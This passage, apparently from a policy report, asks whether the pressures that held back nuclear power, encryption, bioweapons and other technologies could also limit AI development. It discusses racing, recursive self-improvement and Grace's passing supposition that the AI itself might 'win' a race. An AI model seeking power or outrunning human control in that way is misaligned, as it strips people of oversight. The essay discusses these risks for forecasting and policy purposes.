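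The timing supports Nordhaus, but the 1979 comparison reflects more than new safety rules. Utilities finishing plants in the 1980s had also faced high inflation and weak electricity demand, which gave some of them reason to slow construction. Nordhaus accepts that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs contributed. Some of the rules may also have made builders pay for safety that the early plants lacked. For example, designers had not considered earthquakes until a plant was proposed near California's San Andreas fault. The low prices of the 1960s are therefore not a fair measure of what a safe plant should cost.

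The cost figures are disputed. Nordhaus takes them from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It found much milder cost increases in many countries than in the United States, and falling costs in some countries and periods, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting favourable data, ignoring problems with the French figures and relying on overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) reply in *Apples and oranges* that their critics confuse several measures of cost.

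Leaving out interest matters because delay is expensive even when the work itself costs no more. Suppose a utility borrows equal amounts at the end of each year for T years at an interest rate r. When the plant opens, the debt exceeds the overnight cost by a factor of

((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

At 10% interest, financing multiplies the construction cost by 1.22 for a plant that takes five years to build and by 1.78 for one that takes twelve. Koomey and colleagues' objection therefore makes nuclear power look worse, but it also makes delays from lawsuits, new rules and stoppages look more damaging. High interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made these delays more expensive.

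Growth in American electricity demand slowed at about the same time. Before the 1973 oil crisis, electricity use had grown by around 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. Afterwards it grew by 2–3% a year, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that never materialized, and they cancelled more than 100 of them. No reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 was finished, and orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1973 the government had forecast that nuclear plants would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth.

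Public opposition is easier to assess by comparing countries, as the research group AI Impacts does in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power. In the United States, local protests stopped a Californian plant in the early 1960s, but the movement never won a national ban. Its influence came through stricter rules, although AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned it that way. In Italy and Germany, voters and politicians ended nuclear power directly, whatever it cost to build. Italy closed its plants after a referendum that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of its voters rejected new ones in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany decided to shut down working reactors after Fukushima. Closing half of them raised operating costs by an estimated $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

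France started with similar nuclear technology and also had protests. The state owned the utility and wanted to depend less on imported oil. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government announced a large building programme without a parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to supply about 70% of French electricity. Construction costs rose in France too, but more slowly than in the United States.

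American utilities stopped ordering reactors because the plants cost too much and customers no longer needed so many of them. Regulation was one of the main reasons for the cost, but nobody has measured how much of a whole plant's cost it accounts for. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* claims that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold, which attributes nearly the entire increase to one cause.

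The stall in construction also slowed the development of reactors. Companies that build few plants have little chance to test designs and learn from them, partly because each full-scale trial costs billions. Jeffrey Heninger points out in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that a small experimental molten salt reactor in China is based on an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. Even countries that never adopted American rules mostly build types of reactor that engineers developed before 1970.

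Demand and rules have recently shifted in nuclear power's favour. Technology companies want steady electricity for data centres, and *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they will pay extra for it. Microsoft is reportedly paying about $100 per megawatt-hour for power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, close to the US energy department's estimate for a new plant. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that loosening the rules to power AI may lead governments to accept more exposure to radiation. Because demand and rules changed at the same time, a revival would not show which mattered more.

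### Does a bigger market bring more invention?

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn asked whether companies introduce more drugs when the number of likely buyers grows. To isolate the effect of demand, they used the changing age of the American population rather than drug sales, because a good new drug creates its own sales. The baby boom produced unusually many young adults in the 1970s and middle-aged people by the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to drug research.

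For each drug category, Acemoglu and Linn measured how much people of different ages spent on it. They held that pattern fixed and used changes in each age group's size and income to estimate how the category's potential market changed. They then compared those changes with the number of new drugs approved between 1970 and 2000. Because they compared each category with itself over time, lasting differences between categories, such as antibiotics and heart medicines, could not explain the result. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs, or about 4% more when generics (copies of existing drugs) were excluded.

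The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois et al., 2015) used sales data from several countries and found that a 1% larger expected market brought only about 0.23% more new drugs. Both estimates also concern which diseases companies work on. A company that expects more elderly patients can move researchers from one disease to another, so part of the effect may not be additional invention. Even so, this is better evidence than Concorde that customers affect what engineers and scientists develop, because the number of customers changed for an unrelated reason.

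### Can ethical objections stop research that people want to do?

The biologists' voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research lasted less than two years. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for it in July 1974. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to extend it and proposed safety measures graded by risk. In June 1976, according to Issues in Science and Technology, the National Institutes of Health turned the proposals into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The agency began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as the early fears came to look exaggerated, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

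The biologists had asked for time to assess particular dangers, and most of them wanted to resume the work. Laboratories could meet the new requirements with sealed equipment and weakened bacteria. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can delay research for a defined purpose, but not that they can give up a valuable technology.

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for longer-lasting cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and searching the literature, then choose a promising one, estimate how much value people gave up and examine why. They have studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

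Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Heninger's geoengineering study for AI Impacts, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place, because most climate scientists opposed the idea and environmental groups campaigned against specific tests. Without field evidence that the method was safe, governments had a reason not to use it.

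But the trillions are the benefit to the whole world, and nobody could collect them. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would have a net gain of around $10 billion a year. That country would also risk a quarrel with its neighbours over any change in their rainfall. The lack of a customer may explain the restraint as much as the objections do. The restraint has also weakened. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

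In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance, as in an ordinary trial. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that using these trials sooner could have brought vaccines two months earlier. He values those two months at $0.8–1.8 trillion for the United States alone, by spreading the pandemic's total cost evenly over 25 months.

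That estimate depends on preparations being complete by July 2020. Researchers have to manufacture the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that causes only mild illness. Heninger reports that this usually takes 12–18 months and could take as little as eight. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation would have lasted until September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. Researchers would therefore have saved time only if they had prepared in less than eight months or skipped steps.

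Challenge trials are also allowed, and according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*, they are standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and some other diseases. AI Impacts has instead identified a source of caution. In the United States, committees called institutional review boards must approve research on people. A board that approves a harmful study faces disgrace, but it gets little credit for a successful one and no blame for deaths caused by delay. Companies cannot appeal against its decisions. The boards can withstand strong commercial pressure because their members do not share in the profits.

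AI Impacts concludes that social norms are most effective when people also condemn those who break the rules, so that a company would lose its reputation as well as pay a fine. It also concludes that a few respected scientists can open or close a field that is still small, and that memorable accidents influence policy for decades. The main weakness, which the group acknowledges, is that it often cannot tell whether any particular company or government could have captured the value at stake. If none could, the case is not evidence that anyone resisted a temptation.

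The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys a much wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some delays were unintended. English entrepreneurs neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are decisions to stop. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 200 times the yield of the largest ever tested, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. The Soviet government refused to fund OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

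Maas finds that some governments stopped because they thought a technology would not work, cost too much or duplicated something they had. Others stopped because of rivalry between departments. He finds that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion decided the matter in only a few cases. He thinks restraint is easier when a technology needs a long and uncertain programme with nothing to sell along the way, and when a single institution controls it. Both conditions resemble those under which a military buyer can cap a weapon. They also suggest that weak demand explains many of his cases better than ethics does.

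### Why did controls on germ weapons and encryption fail?

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its work on them. From about 1973 it hid much of the programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

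The convention had no inspections, and the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments doubted this but could not disprove it until a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the outbreak.

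The United States gave up its biological weapons, but it decided to do so in 1969, before the convention existed. It already had nuclear weapons, and President Nixon's advisers doubted that germs were of much military use. The Americans therefore lost little by joining the convention. It did not stop the Soviet leaders, who believed the Americans were cheating too. But it did mean that any biological weapons programme had to be secret, and no country today openly has one. The taboo may have kept smaller states from seeking these weapons, although there is little evidence of why some never tried.

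Strong encryption spread publicly despite government controls. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, like a missile, and in practice let companies export mass-market products only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. The 128-bit keys that American customers could use had 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for any computer to search. In 1993 the government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but given government agencies a copy of the key.

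These controls failed for several reasons:

- A programmer could copy the software at no cost. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book.
- Businesses wanted it. Online shops and banks needed encryption that criminals could not break, and American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers.
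- The permitted keys were too weak. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers.
- Courts began to treat computer code as speech, which the US constitution protects.

The US government moved most encryption from the munitions list to ordinary export controls in 1996 and removed most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. Demand probably mattered most. Intelligence agencies had the same reasons for wanting the controls as they had from the start, but a large and growing industry now needed strong encryption to sell things. For several years, though, the rules left many people outside the United States using weaker software than Americans did.

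Regulators can see a nuclear reactor being built, construction takes years, and only a few companies can supply one. None of this was true of encryption software, and biological weapons were easy enough to hide in buildings with an innocent purpose.

### How much can selected cases prove?

All these histories suffer from selection bias, because people write far more about technologies that changed the world than about proposals that a committee turned down. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is, since abandoned projects are either forgotten or later seem as if they could never have worked. That is plausible but hard to test, because so little is written about those projects.

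Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies and gave up 20. If records survive for 75 of the 80 they pursued but only five of the 20 they gave up, a historian will find restraint in about 6% of cases rather than the true 20%. A researcher who searches only for restraint will find the same five cases and none of the technologies that governments pursued. Neither could work out the true rate from the cases they have.

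AI Impacts searches in the second way, starting with cases that look like restraint. This can show that restraint sometimes happens and suggest how it works, but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more candidates that the group has not investigated, such as airships and fracking. Heninger also includes the cloning of an army's best soldiers, which nobody has done, but probably no army wanted to wait 20 years for the clones to grow up. Determinists make the opposite selection when they emphasise inventions that several people made independently, because this leaves out inventions that nobody made.

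Selection is less of a problem when researchers choose a group before looking at the outcome. Comparing nuclear power across countries helps because they had access to similar reactors and some rejected the technology. Acemoglu and Linn included drug categories whose markets shrank as well as those that grew. The best example among weapons is Maas's count of between 31 and 38 states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes, most of which abandoned them. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so restraint by most states did not prevent the technology from being developed.

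## Why might AI escape the pressures that limited earlier technologies?

Military buyers lost interest in faster bombers, airlines would not pay for Concorde, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors. People who expect AI to escape such limits argue that it differs from these technologies in ways that matter. Their argument has five premises:

1. Earlier technologies met limits only where the payoff was modest, a substitute did much the same job, or one buyer could decide the matter.
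2. AI is useful in almost every activity, so its developers cannot run out of requirements to meet.
3. Private customers and investors pay for it, so no ministry can end it by cancelling a programme.
4. Any company or country that stops loses ground to those that continue.
5. AI may speed up its own development and leave outsiders little time to react.

The conclusion is that the pressures that limited earlier technologies will not limit AI. Few writers make every part of this argument. In the boldest version, an essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They argue that barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor. They base their case on substitutes, usefulness and rivalry, while the premise about self-improvement comes mostly from other writers.

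AI's wide usefulness and private funding weaken buyers' power to limit it, but a government can restrict things it does not buy, as American regulators did with supersonic flights over land. Only rivalry and speed are reasons to doubt that regulation will limit AI. Someone could therefore accept that AI will always have customers and still expect laws to slow it down.

### Were the limited technologies all weak cases?

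Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons, which had no substitute, and cite three failed attempts to control a technology. In the 15th and 16th centuries, Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism spread anyway. In the early 19th century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States gave up most of its controls on encryption. Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

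In all three cases, governments were mainly trying to stop people from copying or using something that already existed. Copying a spinning machine from smuggled drawings costs far less than inventing a better one. The cases are therefore good evidence about how technology spreads, but weak evidence about whether governments can slow the development of the next AI model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture sets no date, so it allows for centuries of delay.

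Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that economic forces are so powerful. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists fields where she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics held back something valuable. For example, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also points to delays that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed around 300,000 Americans in 1930.

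The vaccine example partly fits the premise that limits appear where payoffs are modest, because most strep A deaths occur in poorer countries, where a manufacturer would earn little. Penicillin fits the premise less well. The payoff was enormous and no other treatment was as effective, yet the response took eleven years, so a large payoff does not guarantee a quick response. But few people were looking for antibiotics in 1928, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are already looking for ways to improve AI.

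Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, gives a shorter list of technologies that humanity has declined to develop or stopped advancing, including human cloning, genetic changes that children would inherit, and advanced biological weapons. Cloning is a better example than the weapons, which are a poor one because the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme to develop them.

In his reply for the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites, then narrow the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. If people neglect a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage was not decisive. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, and he is right unless determinists judge the advantage before they know whether people adopted the technology. Barnett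 and colleagues have done that for AI by predicting that it will be overwhelmingly useful. AI is therefore a fair test of their theory, but it cannot be evidence for the theory until the outcome is known.

### Could AI's customers ever have enough?

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner makes a worker more productive, but each room still needs a person. If a robot can do the whole job, a manufacturer can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to virtually every job. AI developers would then have customers across the economy.

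A simple inequality shows why the number of uses matters. A developer has a commercial reason to make a better model if

ΔV₁ + ΔV₂ + … + ΔVₙ > C

where each ΔV is the extra amount that customers in one line of work would pay for the improvement, and C is the cost of making it. For a missile there is one important customer, so n = 1, and the left side falls to zero when that customer is satisfied. If AI has thousands of uses, some customers will want more after others have enough.

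But the total can fall below C long before it reaches zero. Suppose a better model would be worth an extra $10 million to each of 500 industries, or $5 billion in total. If 400 of them already find the old model good enough, the improvement will bring in only $1 billion. A developer that spent $2 billion on it would lose money, even though 100 industries still wanted it. High prices similarly cut short production of the F-22 fighter and the Zumwalt destroyer, though the government still wanted their capabilities.

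The most capable models have been getting more expensive to train. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at the frontier developer Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these estimates imply that the largest runs have become about 2.7 times as expensive each year. If that continued for three years, the cost would rise nearly twentyfold, and the extra value of a new model would have to grow as much to keep up.

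Older AI capabilities are becoming cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect much of the mental work current systems can do to become a commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. Customers with routine tasks might then have little reason to pay for a better model.

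Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where each side may need the best system available. The US Air Force was in the same position when the Soviet Union strengthened its missile silos. So the premise that customers will never have enough is most convincing where they have opponents.

Drago and Aguirre argue that less dangerous kinds of AI could replace the kind that Barnett and colleagues expect. Aguirre wants a hard limit on the computation used to train and run a model, with security features in the chips to verify it. He thinks humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from systems below the limit. Drago favours AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. His model is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. He also expects assistive tools to improve faster than automated workers,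 because more customers would give developers quicker feedback.

The comparison with energy is imperfect because electricity from a solar panel does the same work as electricity from a coal plant, while an AI assistant still needs a worker. Barnett and colleagues emphasise this disadvantage. Drago also admits that the market for assistive tools would shrink if automation took away people's incomes. Both sides have money at stake. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users.

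### Does it matter that private money pays?

President Kennedy could cancel the B-70 bomber because the government was its only customer, but no president could cancel AI the same way, because companies and individuals pay for most of it. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

Private investors can also lose interest, and the recent pace depends on their spending more each year. Genewein and colleagues combine three sources of growth in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it:

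- Investment multiplies it by 2.5 each year.
- Better hardware multiplies it by 1.5.
- Better algorithms multiply it by 3.

Rising investment, better chips and better algorithms together give growth of about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, growth would be 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of 11. Development would therefore slow but not stop. The slowdown may be larger than this, since improving chips and algorithms also costs money.

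Drago adds that private profit did not start the industry. Wealthy donors who expected no return pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although secrecy might have been more profitable. He concludes that such choices brought human-level AI decades closer. His examples show that a few people's decisions mattered, but "decades" is a guess, since several groups were already working on language models. The examples also don't show that AI would be easy to stop now that investors expect a return.

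Drago's more useful argument is that money does not reliably produce progress, because few people can improve the best models. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and raised the offer by $500 million after the researcher refused. If skill is that scarce, researchers could slow even a rich developer by declining to work for it.

### What do rivals gain by continuing?

Barnett and colleagues claim that a country that refused AI would fall behind, and other writers extend this claim to developers. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He predicted that once the leading developer could build a system capable of destroying the world, five others would be able to within two years. She also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected efforts to slow AI through regulation to fail because politicians,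 voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

The claim about countries concerns adoption, and a country can adopt AI without developing its own models, just as most countries fly aircraft they did not build. A country that used foreign AI would depend on its supplier, and a government that found this unacceptable would have a reason to build its own. But whether such dependence is acceptable is a political judgement that does not follow from the usefulness of AI alone.

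In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) questions whether competition over AI is really an arms race. The winner of an arms race takes what the loser had, but a dangerous enough AI system could destroy both sides. She adds that the winner may be the AI itself. In her simple games, a player should build the AI system if disaster is unlikely and refuse if it is nearly certain. At risks in between, each player does best by copying the other, so both may hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

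This reasoning restrains only people who believe the danger is high. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 1% still has a reason to race, especially if they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits, as Barnett and colleagues do. People therefore disagree about racing largely because they disagree about the risk.

Grace also thinks slowing AI would take less formal agreement than people claim. Governments can adopt similar rules because they have similar interests, and researchers can avoid a subject because their colleagues disapprove. She observes that countries with different cultures have taken similar approaches to risky technologies. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Regulators also wouldn't need to understand AI well to slow it down, since badly designed rules often cause delays.

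The pessimists concede that if rivals are two years behind, a leading developer that stopped would delay the most dangerous systems by up to two years. Yudkowsky thinks that is far too little to prevent a catastrophe. Grace replies that public opinion and relations between countries can change a great deal in two years, and that people might use the time to win a longer delay.

### Could AI outrun its constraints?

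In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Barnett and colleagues say only that automating the industries behind innovation would bring an unprecedented age of invention.

AI self-improvement could weaken outside pressures. A developer whose systems did most of its research would depend less on scarce engineers. Capabilities might also change faster than legislators could write rules about them.

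The outcome depends on whether each advance makes the next one quicker. Suppose capability doubles in the first 12 months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r = 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling every year. If r is greater than 1, progress slows. If r is less than 1, the time needed for any number of doublings stays below

12 / (1 − r) months

With r = 0.8, the limit is 60 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite within five years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues consider sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in natural systems usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite. They say nobody knows when such frictions would begin to slow AI research.

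Grace says people who worry about AI tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. In her account, they assume that a feedback loop is arbitrarily strong and that a rule is worthless if it misses some dangerous projects. She allows that this may be unfair to them, but the formula supports her warning. With r = 0.98, each doubling is still faster than the last, yet the total time approaches 600 months, or 50 years. The argument therefore works only if AI helps a great deal with AI research.

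Automated researchers would still need chips and electricity for their experiments. Even if AI wrote all the code, investors could refuse to pay for more chips and electricity, and governments could restrict their sale. Self-improvement would weaken these pressures most if better algorithms could replace additional hardware.

### What if AI is a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the view that AI is an exception and argued that its transformative effects on the economy and society would take decades. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they still consider AI important, comparing it to electricity, the car and the internet.

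Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which proceeds at its own speed. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses software as an example. A language model is a method, and a code editor that uses it is an application. People begin to adopt the editor when they make simple apps with it, and only later might they change their habits so that everyone has highly personalised software. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that companies cannot speed up this kind of social change by buying more chips. Narayanan also warns that tests of a model do not show whether applications based on it are useful.

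Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI is useful everywhere, it doesn't follow that everyone will quickly pay for it. A hospital, a court and an accountancy firm may all benefit from AI, but each first has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Their argument doesn't depend on new laws to cause this delay. According to the Jotwell review, they consider it premature to legislate against catastrophic harm from human-level AI.

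The thesis that AI is a normal technology is mainly about diffusion, so it does not imply that the best models will stop improving. Some readers took OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 model as support for the thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, replied that these readers might have misunderstood the thesis, and that one product should not change anyone's view of AI's future so much. Investors willing to wait for customers could keep development fast for years.

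The comparison with electricity may also exaggerate the delay. Factories needed new wiring and machinery to use electric motors, whereas many people can use a new AI model on the computers they already own. But changing how an organisation works is harder than getting access to a model, and an accountancy firm can open an account in minutes without changing how it checks its work. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) likewise criticises writers who treat human-level AI as a magical substance that will dissolve human institutions. Those institutions could disappear or change greatly, but AI's technical ability does not show that they will.

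### Where does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Writers on AI policy compare AI with nuclear technology especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. These works cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

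Hatz finds that most of these authors look for more than a policy to copy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. One lesson is that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Nuclear history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered some in the late 1940s.

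The comparison misleads when people overlook important differences:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, so most scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though it may fit military uses.
- Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure nuclear material, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Many authors therefore doubt that a similar agency could monitor AI.
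- AI chips resemble uranium as a scarce physical input, but they give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Once a developer releases a trained model's parameters, other people can use them without repeating the training.
- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.
- The bombing of Hiroshima convinced governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and they have reached no similar agreement about AI.

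Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because it is valuable to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable for people who design policies, but it helps less with forecasting whether outside pressures will limit AI. Nuclear history supports such a forecast only if AI shares the features that led to limits on nuclear technology. Hatz also selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so her sample probably includes few authors who thought the comparison was useless.

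"Nuclear technology" can also support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a writer has weapons or power stations in mind.

### How does AI compare with earlier technologies?

The table gives rough ratings for five technologies. An asterisk marks a disputed entry.

| Technology | Number of buyers | Substitutes | Unit-cost trend | Visibility to inspectors | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
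| Accurate nuclear missiles | One per country | Partial: bombers | Rising | High for silos, low for accuracy | Very high |
| Supersonic airliners | A few airlines | Strong: ordinary jets | High, with no sustained fall | High | Low |
| Nuclear power | Many utilities | Strong: coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Rising in the United States, mixed elsewhere* | High | Indirect |
| Strong encryption | Millions | Weak | Close to zero per copy | Very low | High |
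| AI | Millions | Workers, older models, narrower tools* | Falling per task, rising per frontier model* | High for large data centres, low for software* | High, possibly decisive* |

Researchers dispute the cost trend for nuclear power because they disagree about which countries' figures to trust and whether to count interest. For AI, the dispute is about which of two compatible trends matters more: the falling price of a fixed task, which benefits customers, or the rising cost of the next frontier model, which investors must cover.

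Whether AI has substitutes is disputed, and the answer depends on what customers want. A worker or an older model may be good enough for customers who want a particular task done, but those who want a system that can take over any job have no alternative. This is why Barnett and colleagues think AI has no real substitute.

AI's visibility to inspectors is disputed because they might not need to examine software. Baker (2023), whom Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could check AI agreements about as well as they have checked nuclear ones if they focus on chips and develop suitable methods in advance. Others doubt this because algorithms keep improving and the same chips have many harmless uses.

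Estimates of AI's military value vary even more widely. Some strategists in Hatz's review expect that AI far beyond human ability would give whoever has it such dominance that rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's projects. If AI is a normal technology, its military benefits would probably arrive more gradually, giving opponents time to respond.

No earlier technology in the table has the same combination of features as AI, and with only five cases and five features, a single feature can easily appear to explain every outcome. The closest match also changes as a model moves from training into use. A developer training a frontier model resembles the builder of a nuclear plant, because it needs large sites and heavy spending in advance and relies on only a few suppliers. If the developer then releases the model's parameters, anyone can copy them, much like encryption software. Governments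 and investors therefore have much more control over whether a developer trains the next model than over who uses one that is already public.

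## Can governments restrain AI developers as customers?

A government's influence as a customer depends on its share of a company's sales, and that share can change quickly. The US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962, but just over a third of those they sold in 1968.

### How did Washington lose its hold on the chip industry?

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959. The first chips sold for about $50 each, much more than separate components that did the same work. Two government programmes bought them anyway because they needed small, light and reliable electronics. The Air Force chose chips for the Minuteman II missile's guidance computer, and Draper's laboratory at MIT chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer.

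The economist John Tilton published figures for the American industry in 1971. The last column is a calculation from them.

| Year | US output ($ million) | Average price ($) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1962 | 4 | 50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | 31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | 18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | 8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1966 | 148 | 5.05 | 53% | 78 |
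| 1967 | 228 | 3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | 2.33 | 37% | 115 |

The government spent more on chips every year, but its share of purchases fell because private demand grew faster. Its early orders helped to increase that demand. By filling them, manufacturers learned to make chips with fewer defects, and the average price fell by 95% in six years, so computer makers could afford chips too.

By the late 1970s the armed forces bought roughly a tenth of American semiconductors, and manufacturers designed new products mainly for computer makers and other private customers. The Pentagon found that its weapons often contained older chips than commercial equipment did. In 1980 it began a programme to develop faster chips for military use. The programme cost around $1 billion over the decade. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to use commercial parts and standards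 wherever they could. Chips improved rapidly throughout this period, while the Pentagon went from specifying them to buying what the market offered.

The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore kept their influence over supercomputers for longer, because few other customers could afford the fastest machines. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and the laboratories ordered machines before anyone had built them. IBM designed its Stretch computer for Los Alamos in the late 1950s. Stretch was slower than IBM had promised and lost money, but the company reused many of its ideas in commercial computers.

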